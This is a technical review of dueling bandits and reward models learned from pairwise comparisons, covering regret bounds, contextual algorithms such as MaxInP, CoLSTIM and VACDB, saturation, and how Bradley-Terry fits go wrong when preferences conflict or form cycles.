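With few questions, the parts of a regret bound that do not grow with T, such as RUCB's K² term, can matter more than the part that does. RMED, for example, begins by comparing every pair once, which takes 4,950 questions for 100 options. RMED2FH, the variant whose regret Komiyama and colleagues proved to match the lower bound, begins by comparing every pair several times. With their settings and T = 10,000, it needs seven duels per pair, or 34,650 in all, so it would use up all 10,000 questions before finishing this initial stage.

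The allowance that RMED can add to ln t when deciding which options remain candidates is also large. In the experiments it was 0.3 × K^1.01, or about 31 for 100 options. After 200 questions ln t is 5.3, and it would take about 44 trillion rounds to equal the allowance. Leaving the allowance out is risky. When Komiyama and colleagues did so, the regret after 10 million rounds was 100 times higher with 128 rankers than with 16.

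The lower bound can be just as misleading over a short run. For an option that loses to the best by 0.01, the formula gives a regret of about 230 at T = 10,000. Showing that option in every round, without learning anything, would give a regret of only 100.

The same problem affects results on sample complexity. Saad and colleagues also estimate how many duels it takes to find a strong opponent for a weak option i. If s of the K options beat i by at least Δ, finding one takes on the order of K/(sΔ²) duels, while certifying its win takes about ln(1/δ)/Δ², where δ is the permitted chance of error. With 100 options, a single suitable opponent and δ = 0.05, the search takes about 33 times as many duels as the certification, ignoring constants. Asymptotic analyses hold K fixed and let δ shrink towards zero, so the search looks unimportant. In simulations with 100 to 900 options, an earlier method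 with good asymptotic guarantees needed far more comparisons than theirs as the number of options grew.

### How the target changes the cost

Switching to weak regret can remove the dependence on T. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) uses a yes-or-no version, in which a round is a failure only if neither option shown is the Condorcet winner. Its algorithm, Winner Stays, scores each option by its wins minus its losses and always compares the two highest scorers. The current champion meets challengers one after another, and its score rises with each one it defeats, so replacing it takes a longer and longer run of losses. Once the best option has been champion for a while, it is unlikely ever to be replaced, and it appears in every duel. The expected number of failures therefore stays below a constant, however many rounds are played.

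The constant can be very large because it grows as K² (K log K if the options have a total order) and as the inverse cube of the smallest margin in the matrix. With six options and a smallest margin of 0.01, as in the arXiv data if one ignores the tie between rankers 4 and 6, the general bound is about 2.3 million failures. It guarantees nothing for shorter runs, although Winner Stays did better than RUCB in the experiments. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) proves that for every algorithm and every T there is a fixed matrix on which weak regret is of order √(KT). The two results are compatible because the difficult matrix can change with T, with smaller margins for longer runs.

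Looking for the Borda winner can make regret grow much faster. An option's Borda score is easy to estimate from its win rate against random opponents, but those opponents are often bad, and people have to see them. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) measures regret by how far the Borda scores of both options shown fall below the best score. It constructs a case in which half the options are good and half are bad. Any two good options are evenly matched, so comparing them doesn't help identify the best one. They differ only in how often they beat the bad options, which is slightly more or slightly less than 75% of the time. To find the best option, the algorithm has to keep showing bad ones, and each such duel adds at least 1/4 to the regret.

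Suppose the best option's Borda score is ε above that of the other good ones. Identifying it takes on the order of K/ε² high-regret duels, while never identifying it adds regret of about εT. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) shows that regret is at least on the order of the smaller of these two amounts. The worst case is when they are equal, at ε = (K/T)^(1/3), which gives regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). Wu and colleagues prove that the T^(2/3) rate remains even when the algorithm knows features of each pair and the win probabilities depend linearly on them. If only one of the two options shown counted towards regret, ordinary bandit methods would achieve regret of about √T. Going from 10,000 rounds to 10 million multiplies √T by about 32 and T^(2/3) by 100.

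### When a few comparisons are decisive

If the only goal is to identify the Borda winner, the number of comparisons needed depends on the gap between the winner's Borda score and each other option's. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) prove in *Sparse Dueling Bandits* that, without further assumptions, this number is proportional to the sum of 1/(gap)² over the losing options, up to logarithmic factors. On the arXiv matrix, ranker 2 accounts for about three quarters of that sum, because its Borda score is only 0.026 below ranker 1's.

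Averaging over opponents can hide a clear difference between two options. Suppose two leading options do equally well against every opponent but one, and one of them beats that opponent 20 percentage points more often. With n options, their Borda scores differ by only about 0.2/n, and detecting that difference by random duels takes on the order of n² comparisons. An algorithm that looks for the decisive opponent needs only about n log n. The one Jamieson and colleagues propose compares all the remaining options with the same random opponents, then drops any option that is clearly behind another on the few opponents where the two differ most.

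On simulated matrices with 10 to 80 options, the number of comparisons it needed grew roughly in proportion to n, while the number for the standard method grew as n². On two sets of web-search rankers, it needed as few as half the comparisons and never named the wrong winner. The web-search results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Jamieson and colleagues removed one ranker that scored too close to the best and did not fit the pattern, and they loosened the elimination rule beyond what their proof covers.

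"Sparse" in their title describes preferences in which only a few matches distinguish the leading options, whereas Wang and colleagues use "sparse" for feedback from a person who has answered few questions. An algorithm can learn more from a few answers when the preference matrix has a few decisive matches, but only if it can find those matches, which also requires answers.

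## How many comparisons does a reward model save?

A reward model can save many comparisons if the options have informative features, but few or none if the algorithm can only tell the options apart. A feature is a measurable property, such as the spiciness of a dish or the weight a ranker puts on page titles. When a few features determine the scores, the algorithm only has to learn how much each one matters, and comparing any pair can help with that.

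### Scores built from features

The standard setting is the linear contextual dueling bandit. Each option i has d numerical features, x(i), and its score is a weighted sum of them, θ·x(i). The algorithm observes the features but has to learn the weights θ. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, which here is θ·(x(i) − x(j)), so fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression. Each comparison is one data point, with the feature differences as inputs and the winner as the outcome.

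Suppose a diner prefers a curry (spiciness 0.9, sweetness 0.2) to a soup (0.3, 0.2). This raises the estimated weight on spiciness, which raises the predicted chance that the diner will prefer any spicier dish to a milder one, including dishes that nobody has compared yet. It provides no information about sweetness, because the two dishes are equally sweet. With 100 dishes, the algorithm estimates two weights instead of 4,950 probabilities, and it still works if the menu changes every day. A property of the diner, such as age, is the same for both dishes, so it cancels out of the difference unless it is combined with a property of the dish, for example as age multiplied by spiciness.

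To keep track of uncertainty, the algorithm adds up a matrix V = Σ zzᵀ, where z is the feature difference in each past comparison. With high probability, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the fitted ones. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where past pairs differed a lot and wide where they differed little. For any two options, it gives an uncertainty about the gap between their scores, here called the *width* of the pair:

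width(i,j) = β √(zᵀV⁻¹z), with z = x(i) − x(j).

The constant β sets the size of the ellipsoid. Suppose that in 50 comparisons the dishes differed only in spiciness, by 0.6, and in another 50 only in sweetness, by 0.2. V then has 18 and 2 on its diagonal. The width is 0.12β for two new dishes that differ only in spiciness, by 0.5, and 0.35β for two that differ only in sweetness, by the same amount. RUCB does not use features, so the 100 comparisons would give it no information about either pair.

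### Three ways to pick the next pair

Algorithms for this setting fit the weights in mostly the same way but choose pairs differently. The invented example below has four options, and the widths already include β.

| | Estimated score | Width with B | Width with C | Width with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| **B** | 0.94 | | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **C** | 0.96 | | | 0.65 |
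| **D** | 0.50 | | | |

MaxInP ("maximum informative pair") comes from Saha and Gopalan's *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020). It first makes a pool of options that could still be the best. An option stays in if its estimated score plus the width reaches the estimated score of each rival. D just qualifies, since 0.50 + 0.55 is more than A's 1.00. MaxInP then shows the pair in the pool with the largest width, regardless of the options' scores. Here that pair is C and D.

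*Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) proposed CoLSTIM, which imitates how the person chooses. A person's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model if they add Gumbel-distributed random noise to each option's score and pick the higher total. CoLSTIM adds similar noise to its estimated scores, scaled by how uncertain they are, and picks the one with the highest total as the first option. The second option is the one with the highest estimated score plus width against the first. If A has the highest total, the second option is C, with an estimated score of 0.96 and a width of 0.30.

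*Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents VACDB, which chooses both options together by picking the pair with the highest sum of the two estimated scores and the width. Here that is B and C, at 0.94 + 0.96 + 0.60 = 2.50, against 2.26 for A and C. The option with the highest estimated score is left out because B and C score only slightly lower and the difference between them is more uncertain.

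The full VACDB algorithm uses this joint rule only when every remaining pair has an extremely small width, which in practice mostly means that one option is left. Until then, it works through a series of layers, each requiring half the uncertainty of the one before. In each layer it compares any pair that is still too uncertain, then drops the options that are clearly behind. Di and colleagues also tested the rule alone, under the name MaxPairUCB. In simulations with 32 options, five features and 4,000 rounds, VACDB had the lowest average regret, while MaxPairUCB and CoLSTIM did slightly better than MaxInP. Di and colleagues suggest that MaxInP did worse because it chooses on uncertainty alone.

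MaxInP also takes longer to choose because it has to examine every pair. With 50 options, Bengs and colleagues measured about 160 seconds per run for MaxInP's choices and about 7 seconds for CoLSTIM's.

### Why the number of options drops out

Saha and Gopalan prove that MaxInP's regret over T rounds is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The regret in each round is the best option's score minus the average score of the two options shown. If the scores stay within a small range, this differs from regret measured in probabilities by at most a constant factor.

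The proof first bounds regret in terms of width. With high probability, the best option is in the pool. Any other option in the pool has an estimated score within one width of the best option's, and that estimated gap can be off by at most one width, so the true gap is at most two widths. MaxInP shows the widest pair in the pool, so each round's regret is at most twice that pair's width.

Each comparison shrinks the ellipsoid in the direction of that pair's feature difference, and there are only d independent directions. After n comparisons in one direction, the width there is about β/√n. If the T comparisons are spread evenly, each direction gets T/d of them, and its widths add up to about 2β√(T/d). The total over d directions is about 2β√(dT). Because d weights can be wrong at once, β grows as √d, so the regret is of order d√T. This does not depend on the number of options, so adding a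 thousand dishes to the menu does not change it if spiciness and sweetness still describe them all.

For K unrelated options, *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* gave a worst-case regret of at least order √(KT). Judging roughly from the two rates, bringing the average regret per round down to ε takes about d²/ε² comparisons with d features and K/ε² without features. With five features, the estimated number of comparisons falls by a factor of 400 for 10,000 options and a factor of four for 100 options. With ten features and 100 options, there is no estimated saving. Constants and logarithms could change these figures a good deal.

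When options are few, there are better bounds. Saha and Gopalan's second algorithm, Sta'D, eliminates options in stages and has regret of order √(dT log K). For ten features and 100 options, this would roughly halve the number of comparisons relative to K/ε². But Bengs and colleagues left staged methods out of their experiments because such methods tend to do poorly in simulations. The abstract of their paper gives a bound of √(dT) for CoLSTIM, but this bound holds only if past comparisons vary enough in every direction. Their general theorem gives d√T. They also prove that no algorithm can beat d√T in the worst case when the features may vary widely, even if only the better of the two options shown counts toward regret.

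### Bradley-Terry without features

If an option's only feature is its identity, each option has its own score and d equals K. The rate d√T then becomes K√T, which is worse than the rate for methods that use no scores. The Bradley-Terry model still has fewer parameters, since it describes 100 options with 99 free scores instead of 4,950 separate probabilities. That difference might suggest a fiftyfold saving.

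Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, show that there is no such saving. Their algorithm, active ranking, assumes nothing about the preference matrix and sorts options by Borda score. To find the single best option, it works like this:

1. Compare every remaining option with a random opponent and update its win rate.
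2. Compute a confidence bound, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds.
3. Accept the leader once it is clearly ahead of the runner-up, and drop any option that is clearly behind the leader.
4. Repeat until every option has a place.

It can also find the top ten or a complete ranking by checking each option against the boundaries between groups. Finding the best option takes, up to logarithmic factors, the Σ 1/gap² comparisons that Jamieson and colleagues found for the Borda winner, plus a term for the winner's lead over the runner-up.

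The surprising part is the lower bound. Take any algorithm that knows the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, and that works for every such model with probabilities between m and 1 − m. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs on average at least

c × ln(1/(2δ)) × Σ 1/gap²

comparisons, where c depends on m and on the shape of the curve. This is the same sum as before. For Bradley-Terry, c is 0.164 if all probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, and 0.07 if they lie between 1/4 and 3/4. The Thurstone model, which uses the normal distribution's curve instead of the logistic one, has nearly the same constants. Knowing the model can therefore save at most a logarithmic factor, apart from constants.

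Heckel and colleagues also rule out the possibility that Bradley-Terry matrices are easier. For any Borda scores that a matrix in this range can produce, some Bradley-Terry matrix in the same range has the same scores. The arXiv probabilities all lie between 0.39 and 0.61, so some Bradley-Terry matrix has the six rankers' Borda scores. For those scores, the formula gives a minimum of about 1,300 comparisons to identify the best ranker with 95% confidence, even for an algorithm that knows the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

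The reason is similar to the one behind Komiyama and colleagues' regret bound. Under Bradley-Terry, raising one option's score to just above the leader's changes only the probabilities in that option's own duels, so even an algorithm that knows the model needs enough of those duels to detect the change. Counting parameters is misleading because, even without the model, an algorithm doesn't have to determine the better option in all 4,950 pairs.

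When options are described by features, an option's score is a weighted sum of those features. Changing the score means changing a weight, which also changes other options' scores and affects the outcomes of their duels. The large reduction in comparisons therefore comes from the features rather than the logistic curve.

The theorem does not cover probabilities close to 0 or 1. If the scores are so far apart that the better option almost always wins, finding the best is a sorting problem. Methods based on sorting need on the order of n log n comparisons for n options. Active ranking needs on the order of n² log n, because it keeps drawing random opponents to separate Borda scores that differ by only 1/(n − 1). For 100 options, that is about 100 times as many comparisons. The saving from sorting depends little on the logistic curve, since sorting works for any preferences that have a consistent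 order and are nearly certain.

Heckel and colleagues compared active ranking with Beat the Mean and with PLPAC, a sorting method for Bradley-Terry preferences, on simulated Bradley-Terry matrices with ten options. Active ranking needed fewer comparisons than either until the outcome of the most lopsided match was nearly certain, when it needed more than both. For this test, the researchers used tighter confidence bounds than their proof allows.

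They then replaced a growing share of the entries in a Bradley-Terry matrix with random numbers. Active ranking stayed accurate throughout, while the other two methods needed many more comparisons and often named the wrong winner. The test somewhat favours active ranking, because it counts any answer other than the Borda winner as wrong, and active ranking was built to find the Borda winner. Still, a method that relies on a model gains at most a logarithmic factor when the model is right, which is a small benefit compared with the errors it can make when the model is wrong.

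### Saturation

The logistic curve can make learning harder when options are described by features. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, so large gaps between scores are hard to tell apart, which is called saturation. The weaker option wins about once in 22,000 duels if the scores differ by 10, and about once in 60,000 if they differ by 11. A few comparisons are enough to show which option is better, but tens of thousands may not show whether the gap is 10 or 11. This matters in a linear model because the algorithm needs the sizes of the gaps to work out the weights.

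The slope of the logistic curve at a given score gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. The slope is 1/4 for an even match and about 1/22,000 for a gap of 10. Older proofs convert errors in predicted probabilities into errors in scores by dividing by the smallest possible slope. If scores lie between −S and S, the largest gap is 2S, so this division multiplies the regret bound by about e^(2S). This factor, usually written κ, is above 22,000 at S = 5.

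A factor of that size makes a bound useless for most purposes. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, d√T is 1,000, and multiplying by κ gives 22 million. But regret cannot exceed 10 per round, or 100,000 in total. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound would fall below the maximum possible regret only after almost 500 million rounds.

The VACDB bound has the same weakness. It replaces √T with the square root of the summed variances of the answers, and Di and colleagues point out that with no randomness at all the regret would be of order d. But the bound also divides by the smallest slope, and under Bradley-Terry the slope and the variance of an answer are both p(1 − p). As matches become more lopsided, both shrink, and dividing by the smaller slope raises the bound more than the smaller variances lower it.

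In practice, a large κ seems to do much less harm. When Di and colleagues multiplied the true weights in their simulation by up to four, VACDB's regret went down, even though the largest score gap at the highest setting was at least 8, for which κ is about 3,000.

Two papers of September 2026 explain why it need not. A good algorithm soon stops showing bad options. Once both options in a pair are close to the best, their scores are close, and the comparison falls on the steep part of the curve. Lopsided comparisons mostly happen in the early rounds, so the worst slope should affect only a part of the bound that hardly grows with T. Both papers prove this for general classes of reward functions. For linear scores, Di, He and Gu had already removed κ from the leading term in 2025.

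*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) presents the GINOP algorithm. GINOP keeps every reward function in the class that fits the answers nearly as well as the best one. The width of a pair is the most that any two of these functions differ on the gap between the pair's scores. GINOP then chooses the pair with the highest total of estimated scores and width, as in VACDB's joint rule. Because fit is measured by the likelihood of the answers, the set of kept functions can stay wide where comparisons are saturated and shrink quickly where they are informative.

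For linear scores, GINOP's regret is of order d√T + κd³, so the factor κ no longer multiplies √T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons is statistically as efficient as learning from direct rewards, because the leading term matches the one for a bandit that sees a noisy numerical reward after each choice. The result describes how regret grows over a long run and leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't show that one comparison is worth one rating. It also assumes that the true reward function is in the class, that scores are bounded, and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

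The second term can be very large. With ten features and S = 5, κd³ is again about 22 million, so the guarantee is informative only after a couple of million rounds. In the paper's experiments, with S = 2, 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than MaxInP and CoLSTIM. This supports the method, but the theorem does not explain the advantage over so short a run, because with ten features κd³ could be as high as 57,000, while the regret could not exceed 8,000.

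Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, propose SI-CDB, which chooses the two options separately. Option a is the one with the highest score under the best-fitting reward function, r₁. The algorithm then searches over every other option b and every plausible reward function r for the pair that maximises

2r(b) − r₁(b) − 2r(a).

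This favours an option that scores well under r₁ and whose score relative to a is much higher under some plausible function than under r₁. With these coefficients, the regret of a round is at most a combination of two errors in the gap between a and b, the pair the person sees. The proof then treats rounds with small errors and rounds with large errors separately. When the errors are small, both options must be nearly as good as the best, and the curve is steep. The number of rounds with large errors is limited, because each one rules out much of what was plausible before.

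For linear scores between −B and B, the regret is of order d√(BT), plus a term of about d²B²e^(4B). With d = 10 features and B = 5, that term is over a trillion, so GINOP has the better guarantee for runs of any realistic length. Zhang and colleagues report no experiments. Each round of SI-CDB requires a computationally demanding search, and GINOP has no efficient implementation for general classes either.

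Their analysis implies that even if only option a matters, the algorithm should compare it with another good option, because the result against a poor one would be predictable. In the Borda example of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, only comparisons with bad options could distinguish the good ones, but that example needs preferences that no single set of scores can produce.

### Scores that are not a weighted sum

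A weighted sum cannot represent a diner who likes medium spice best. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a neural network that scores an option from its features and is trained on the same likelihood as before. One of the paper's two algorithms, NDB-UCB, compares the option with the highest predicted score against the one with the highest score plus width. It computes widths by treating the network as approximately linear, using the output's sensitivity to each parameter as the features. The other algorithm, NDB-TS, draws the rival's advantage at random instead, as in Thompson sampling.

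They tested both on simulated Bradley-Terry answers with five options, five features and two reward functions, 10(θ·x)² and cos(3θ·x). The regret of three linear methods, including CoLSTIM, grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so they never learned to pick the best option. The neural methods had much lower regret. This test is close to the worst case for linear methods, because both functions give x and −x the same score and the features were drawn evenly around zero, so on average a linear fit finds no trend. A reward that merely levelled off at high values would have been a more informative test.

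The theory for neural methods is also far from practice. In the regret bound, an "effective dimension" replaces d, and regret per round is guaranteed to fall only if this dimension grows more slowly than √T. The proof also requires a very wide network. Oh, Park and Paik (2025), in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, report that earlier work needed a width of order T¹⁴, and they reduce this to about T⁶. For 2,000 rounds, T⁶ is still more than 10¹⁹ units per layer, while Verma and colleagues used 50.

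Features can also help without any scores. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, assume only that the preference matrix is a function of the features, from a class chosen in advance. The class can include matrices with cycles, which no reward model can represent. If the class contains the true function, their algorithm achieves the best possible rate of regret. It runs efficiently if there is a fast way to fit functions from the class.

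## What goes wrong when the reward model does not fit the preferences?

When no set of scores fits people's choices, a reward model can rank the wrong option first, and collecting more answers does not help. The fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs people compared. In the data that researchers have checked, the scores mostly preserve the order of the options, but the predicted probabilities are moderately off. Whether a bad fit can be repaired depends on its cause.

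### Four causes of a bad fit

The mildest cause is **the wrong curve**, where the options do have scores but the chance of winning is not the logistic function of the gap between them. Bradley-Terry corresponds to Gumbel noise in the scores, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes, and the Thurstone model to normal noise. The two models differ mainly in how likely upsets are. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, C beats A in 1.2% of duels under Bradley-Terry and in 0.5% under Thurstone.

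If people compare all pairs equally often, fitting the wrong curve does not change the order of the options. A higher-scoring option does better against every opponent under any increasing curve, so it wins more duels, and the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks options by total wins. If people compare some pairs more often than others, the order can change. Suppose a diner answers at random one time in ten, so no dish wins more than 95% of its duels. The true scores are 10 for a curry, 4 for a stew, 2 for a salad and 0 for a soup. The diner compares only curry with soup, stew with salad, and salad with soup. The curry wins 95% of its duels, which gives it a fitted lead of 2.9 over the soup. The stew beats the salad and the salad beats the soup 84% of the time each, which gives a fitted lead of 1.7 in both cases. The fit therefore places the stew 3.4 above the soup and ahead of the curry.

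With **missing features**, scores exist but the model cannot compute them, because its inputs leave out something people care about. A model whose only inputs are spiciness and sweetness cannot learn that a diner avoids peanuts. It will instead penalize whichever of the two tends to go with peanuts. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) treats the choice of features as a separate problem. For tasks such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Together they draw up a short list of measurable features, and comparisons then set only the weights.

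A comparison shows which option won but not why, so it gives little help in finding a missing feature. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that write a critique of two responses before choosing one. A critique counted as flawed if another AI model judged that it did not match a human's closely enough, so the figures are approximate. The critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small open model.

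The third cause is **cycles**. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no scores can reproduce the results, no matter which curve the model uses or how rich its features are.

The fourth is **pooling**. Each person's choices may fit a set of scores perfectly while the combined answers of many people do not. Pooling can produce cycles, as in the earlier case of three equal groups with rotated rankings, but pooled answers can also fail to fit the model without containing a cycle.

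### A worked example

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.55, A beats C with probability 0.55, and B beats C with probability 0.95. There is no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner. But strong stochastic transitivity fails, because it would require A to beat C at least as often as B does. No set of scores can therefore produce these probabilities through an increasing function of score differences.

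A population of consistent people can produce these numbers. Suppose 50% rank the options A, B, C, another 45% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them A, C, B. Option A divides opinion, since 55% put it first and 45% put it last, while 95% prefer B to C.

If people compare each pair 100 times and the results exactly match the true preference probabilities, A wins 110 duels, B wins 140 and C wins 50. The maximum-likelihood scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. With C's score fixed at 0, B's is about 1.33 and A's is about 0.89. These scores predict that B wins 61 duels against A and 79 against C, for a total of 140. The fitted model therefore ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 61% of the time, when the true rate is 45%.

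The result changes with the pairs that people compare:

| Comparisons | Fitted winner | B beats A | A beats C | B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True probabilities* | | 45% | 55% | 95% |
| All pairs equally often | B | 61% | 71% | 79% |
| A–B ten times as often as each other pair | A | 47% | 76% | 74% |
| Only A–B and B–C | A | 45% | 96% | 95% |
| Only A–C and B–C | B | 94% | 55% | 95% |

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove in general that, with unlimited data, fitting Bradley-Terry scores minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The fit is therefore accurate where there are many comparisons but can be badly wrong about pairs that nobody compared, as in the last two rows.

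In this example, B ranks first if people compare A with B less than four times as often as each of the other pairs, and A ranks first if they compare them more often than that. An algorithm that keeps testing the two leading options against each other will eventually rank A first, while one that shows random pairs will rank B first however long it runs. The same issue affects public rankings of language models. On the website Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, and the site ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that these scores assume unbiased sampling of pairs and a network of comparisons that links every model to every other.

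A bad fit can also reverse a comparison between groups of options. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses in two groups. The true log-odds, averaged over all matches between the groups, favour the first group, mainly because one of its responses beats one response in the second group 98% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit still gives the second group the higher average score.

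### Is it an error to put B first?

The prediction that B beats A 61% of the time is wrong, but whether B is the wrong winner depends on the definition of "best". B wins because it has the highest Borda score, at 0.70 against 0.55 for A and 0.25 for C. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited, evenly sampled comparisons always orders the options by Borda score, whatever the true preferences are.

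The case for B is that only 5% of the population rank it last, compared with 45% for A. If a company has to choose one default response for everybody, B may be a reasonable choice even though it narrowly loses to A.

The case for A is that a majority would choose it over either alternative. B leads on Borda score only because it beats C, which nobody proposes choosing. If C were removed, A would win under every definition, even though no one's preference between A and B had changed. Borda scores also give people a reason to answer falsely. If people who rank the options A, B, C claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall, and A would come first once a little over 30% of the whole population did this. When the aim is to find one person's favourite among a few options, A is the better choice, because B's results against C have no bearing on whether that person prefers A.

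A third standard is each option's average value to people, which comparisons alone cannot determine. Suppose A is worth 10 to 55% of people and nothing to the rest, B is worth 5 to everyone, and C is worth 6 to 5% of people and 4 to the rest, independently of how much they value A. These values give exactly the three probabilities in the example. A has the highest average at 5.5, so the Bradley-Terry fit gets the order of average values wrong, even though the majority preference matches that order in every pair. But if A is worth only 8 to its supporters, every probability stays the same, A's average drops to 4.4, and B has the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

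In a three-way cycle where each option beats the next with probability 0.6, a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives all three options the same score. This tie is a reasonable judgment of which option is best, and it agrees with the von Neumann winner. But equal scores predict that each option wins half the time, which is wrong by ten percentage points for every pair. The tie also depends on comparing every pair equally often. If people compare options 1 and 2 twice as often as the other pairs, option 1 gets the highest score because it usually beats option 2.

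*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, scores can reproduce which option wins each pair if and only if there is no cycle. In the A, B, C example, any scores that put A above B and B above C will do this. The Bradley-Terry fit misses them because fitting also involves matching the probabilities. The paper also shows that when three or more people rank many responses, under a standard model of random rankings, a cycle somewhere is almost certain. However, as with the search rankers, a cycle among mediocre options does not stop one option from beating all the others.

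### Pooling people who disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an answer but is missing from the model's input, such as who answered, on what day, or by what criterion. Their main illustration is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on comparisons pooled from all users teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, even though the students who need the money lose far more than the majority gains.

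One test of this effect used a dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the trick prompts.

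Their remedy gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number, and the range is wide where the data conflict. Judging responses by the low end of the range cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A model of this kind can reproduce the A, B, C example exactly if its score distributions use the values given above. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* takes a similar approach, assigning a probability to each point on a rating scale. Someone still has to decide whether to pick the response with the highest average score or the one with the highest worst-case score.

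A range of scores shows that people disagree but not which groups they belong to, and pairwise comparisons may not show this either. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden groups of annotators, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Suppose half the people in one town rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in a second town all six possible rankings are equally common. If each person compares only one pair, every pair splits 50–50 in both towns, so the data are identical. Asking people to rank all three options would distinguish the towns, because nobody in the first town puts B first, while a third of people in the second do. Several answers from the same person would also help if the dataset records who gave them, because anyone in the first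 town who prefers A to B also prefers B to C.

### How consistent are people and AI judges?

People's preferences rarely form cycles when they have to pick a winner. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), crowd workers compared documents retrieved for search queries. When workers had to pick a winner, 96% of document triples were transitive, compared with 75% when they could call a tie. Among triples with at least two ties, only 32% were transitive. We would expect this if workers miss small differences between documents but notice them once they add up.

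Bradley-Terry needs strong transitivity, which fails more often than ordinary transitivity. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) checked a selected part of a Japanese survey in which people ranked types of sushi. All the triples were transitive, but only 69% were strongly transitive. Sampling error may explain some of the remaining 31%, since strong transitivity depends on small differences between estimated probabilities.

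People also contradict themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If the two answers are independent, a 68% repeat rate is about what one would see if people chose the response they favour 80% of the time. This inconsistency is compatible with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes noisy answers, but it makes a single answer weak evidence. The 68% figure is rough because there were only ten participants.

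AI judges vary widely in how often their preferences are intransitive. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues had two models compare answers to a standard set of instructions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive in 4% of cases when the three systems being compared differed clearly in quality and in 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive in 21% to 23% of cases, however far apart the systems were. A judge choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly more consistent than chance. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. All these models are now old, and the two studies used different sets of instructions.

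*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether violations of strong transitivity are more than noise. Seven open models compared every pair among 50 items, with four wordings and both orders of presentation. The tasks were to say which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. The paper then estimated how many violations would appear by chance if a single ordering, with any increasing curve, lay behind the answers. In nearly all cases the models produced more violations than chance would explain. Fixing the wording and the order of presentation did not remove the excess.

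Their explanation is that each model switches between several consistent orderings. They fitted a mixture in which each answer is either random or based on one of a few sets of Bradley-Terry scores. This mixture often predicted unseen answers better than a single set of scores did. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for answers pooled from many people.

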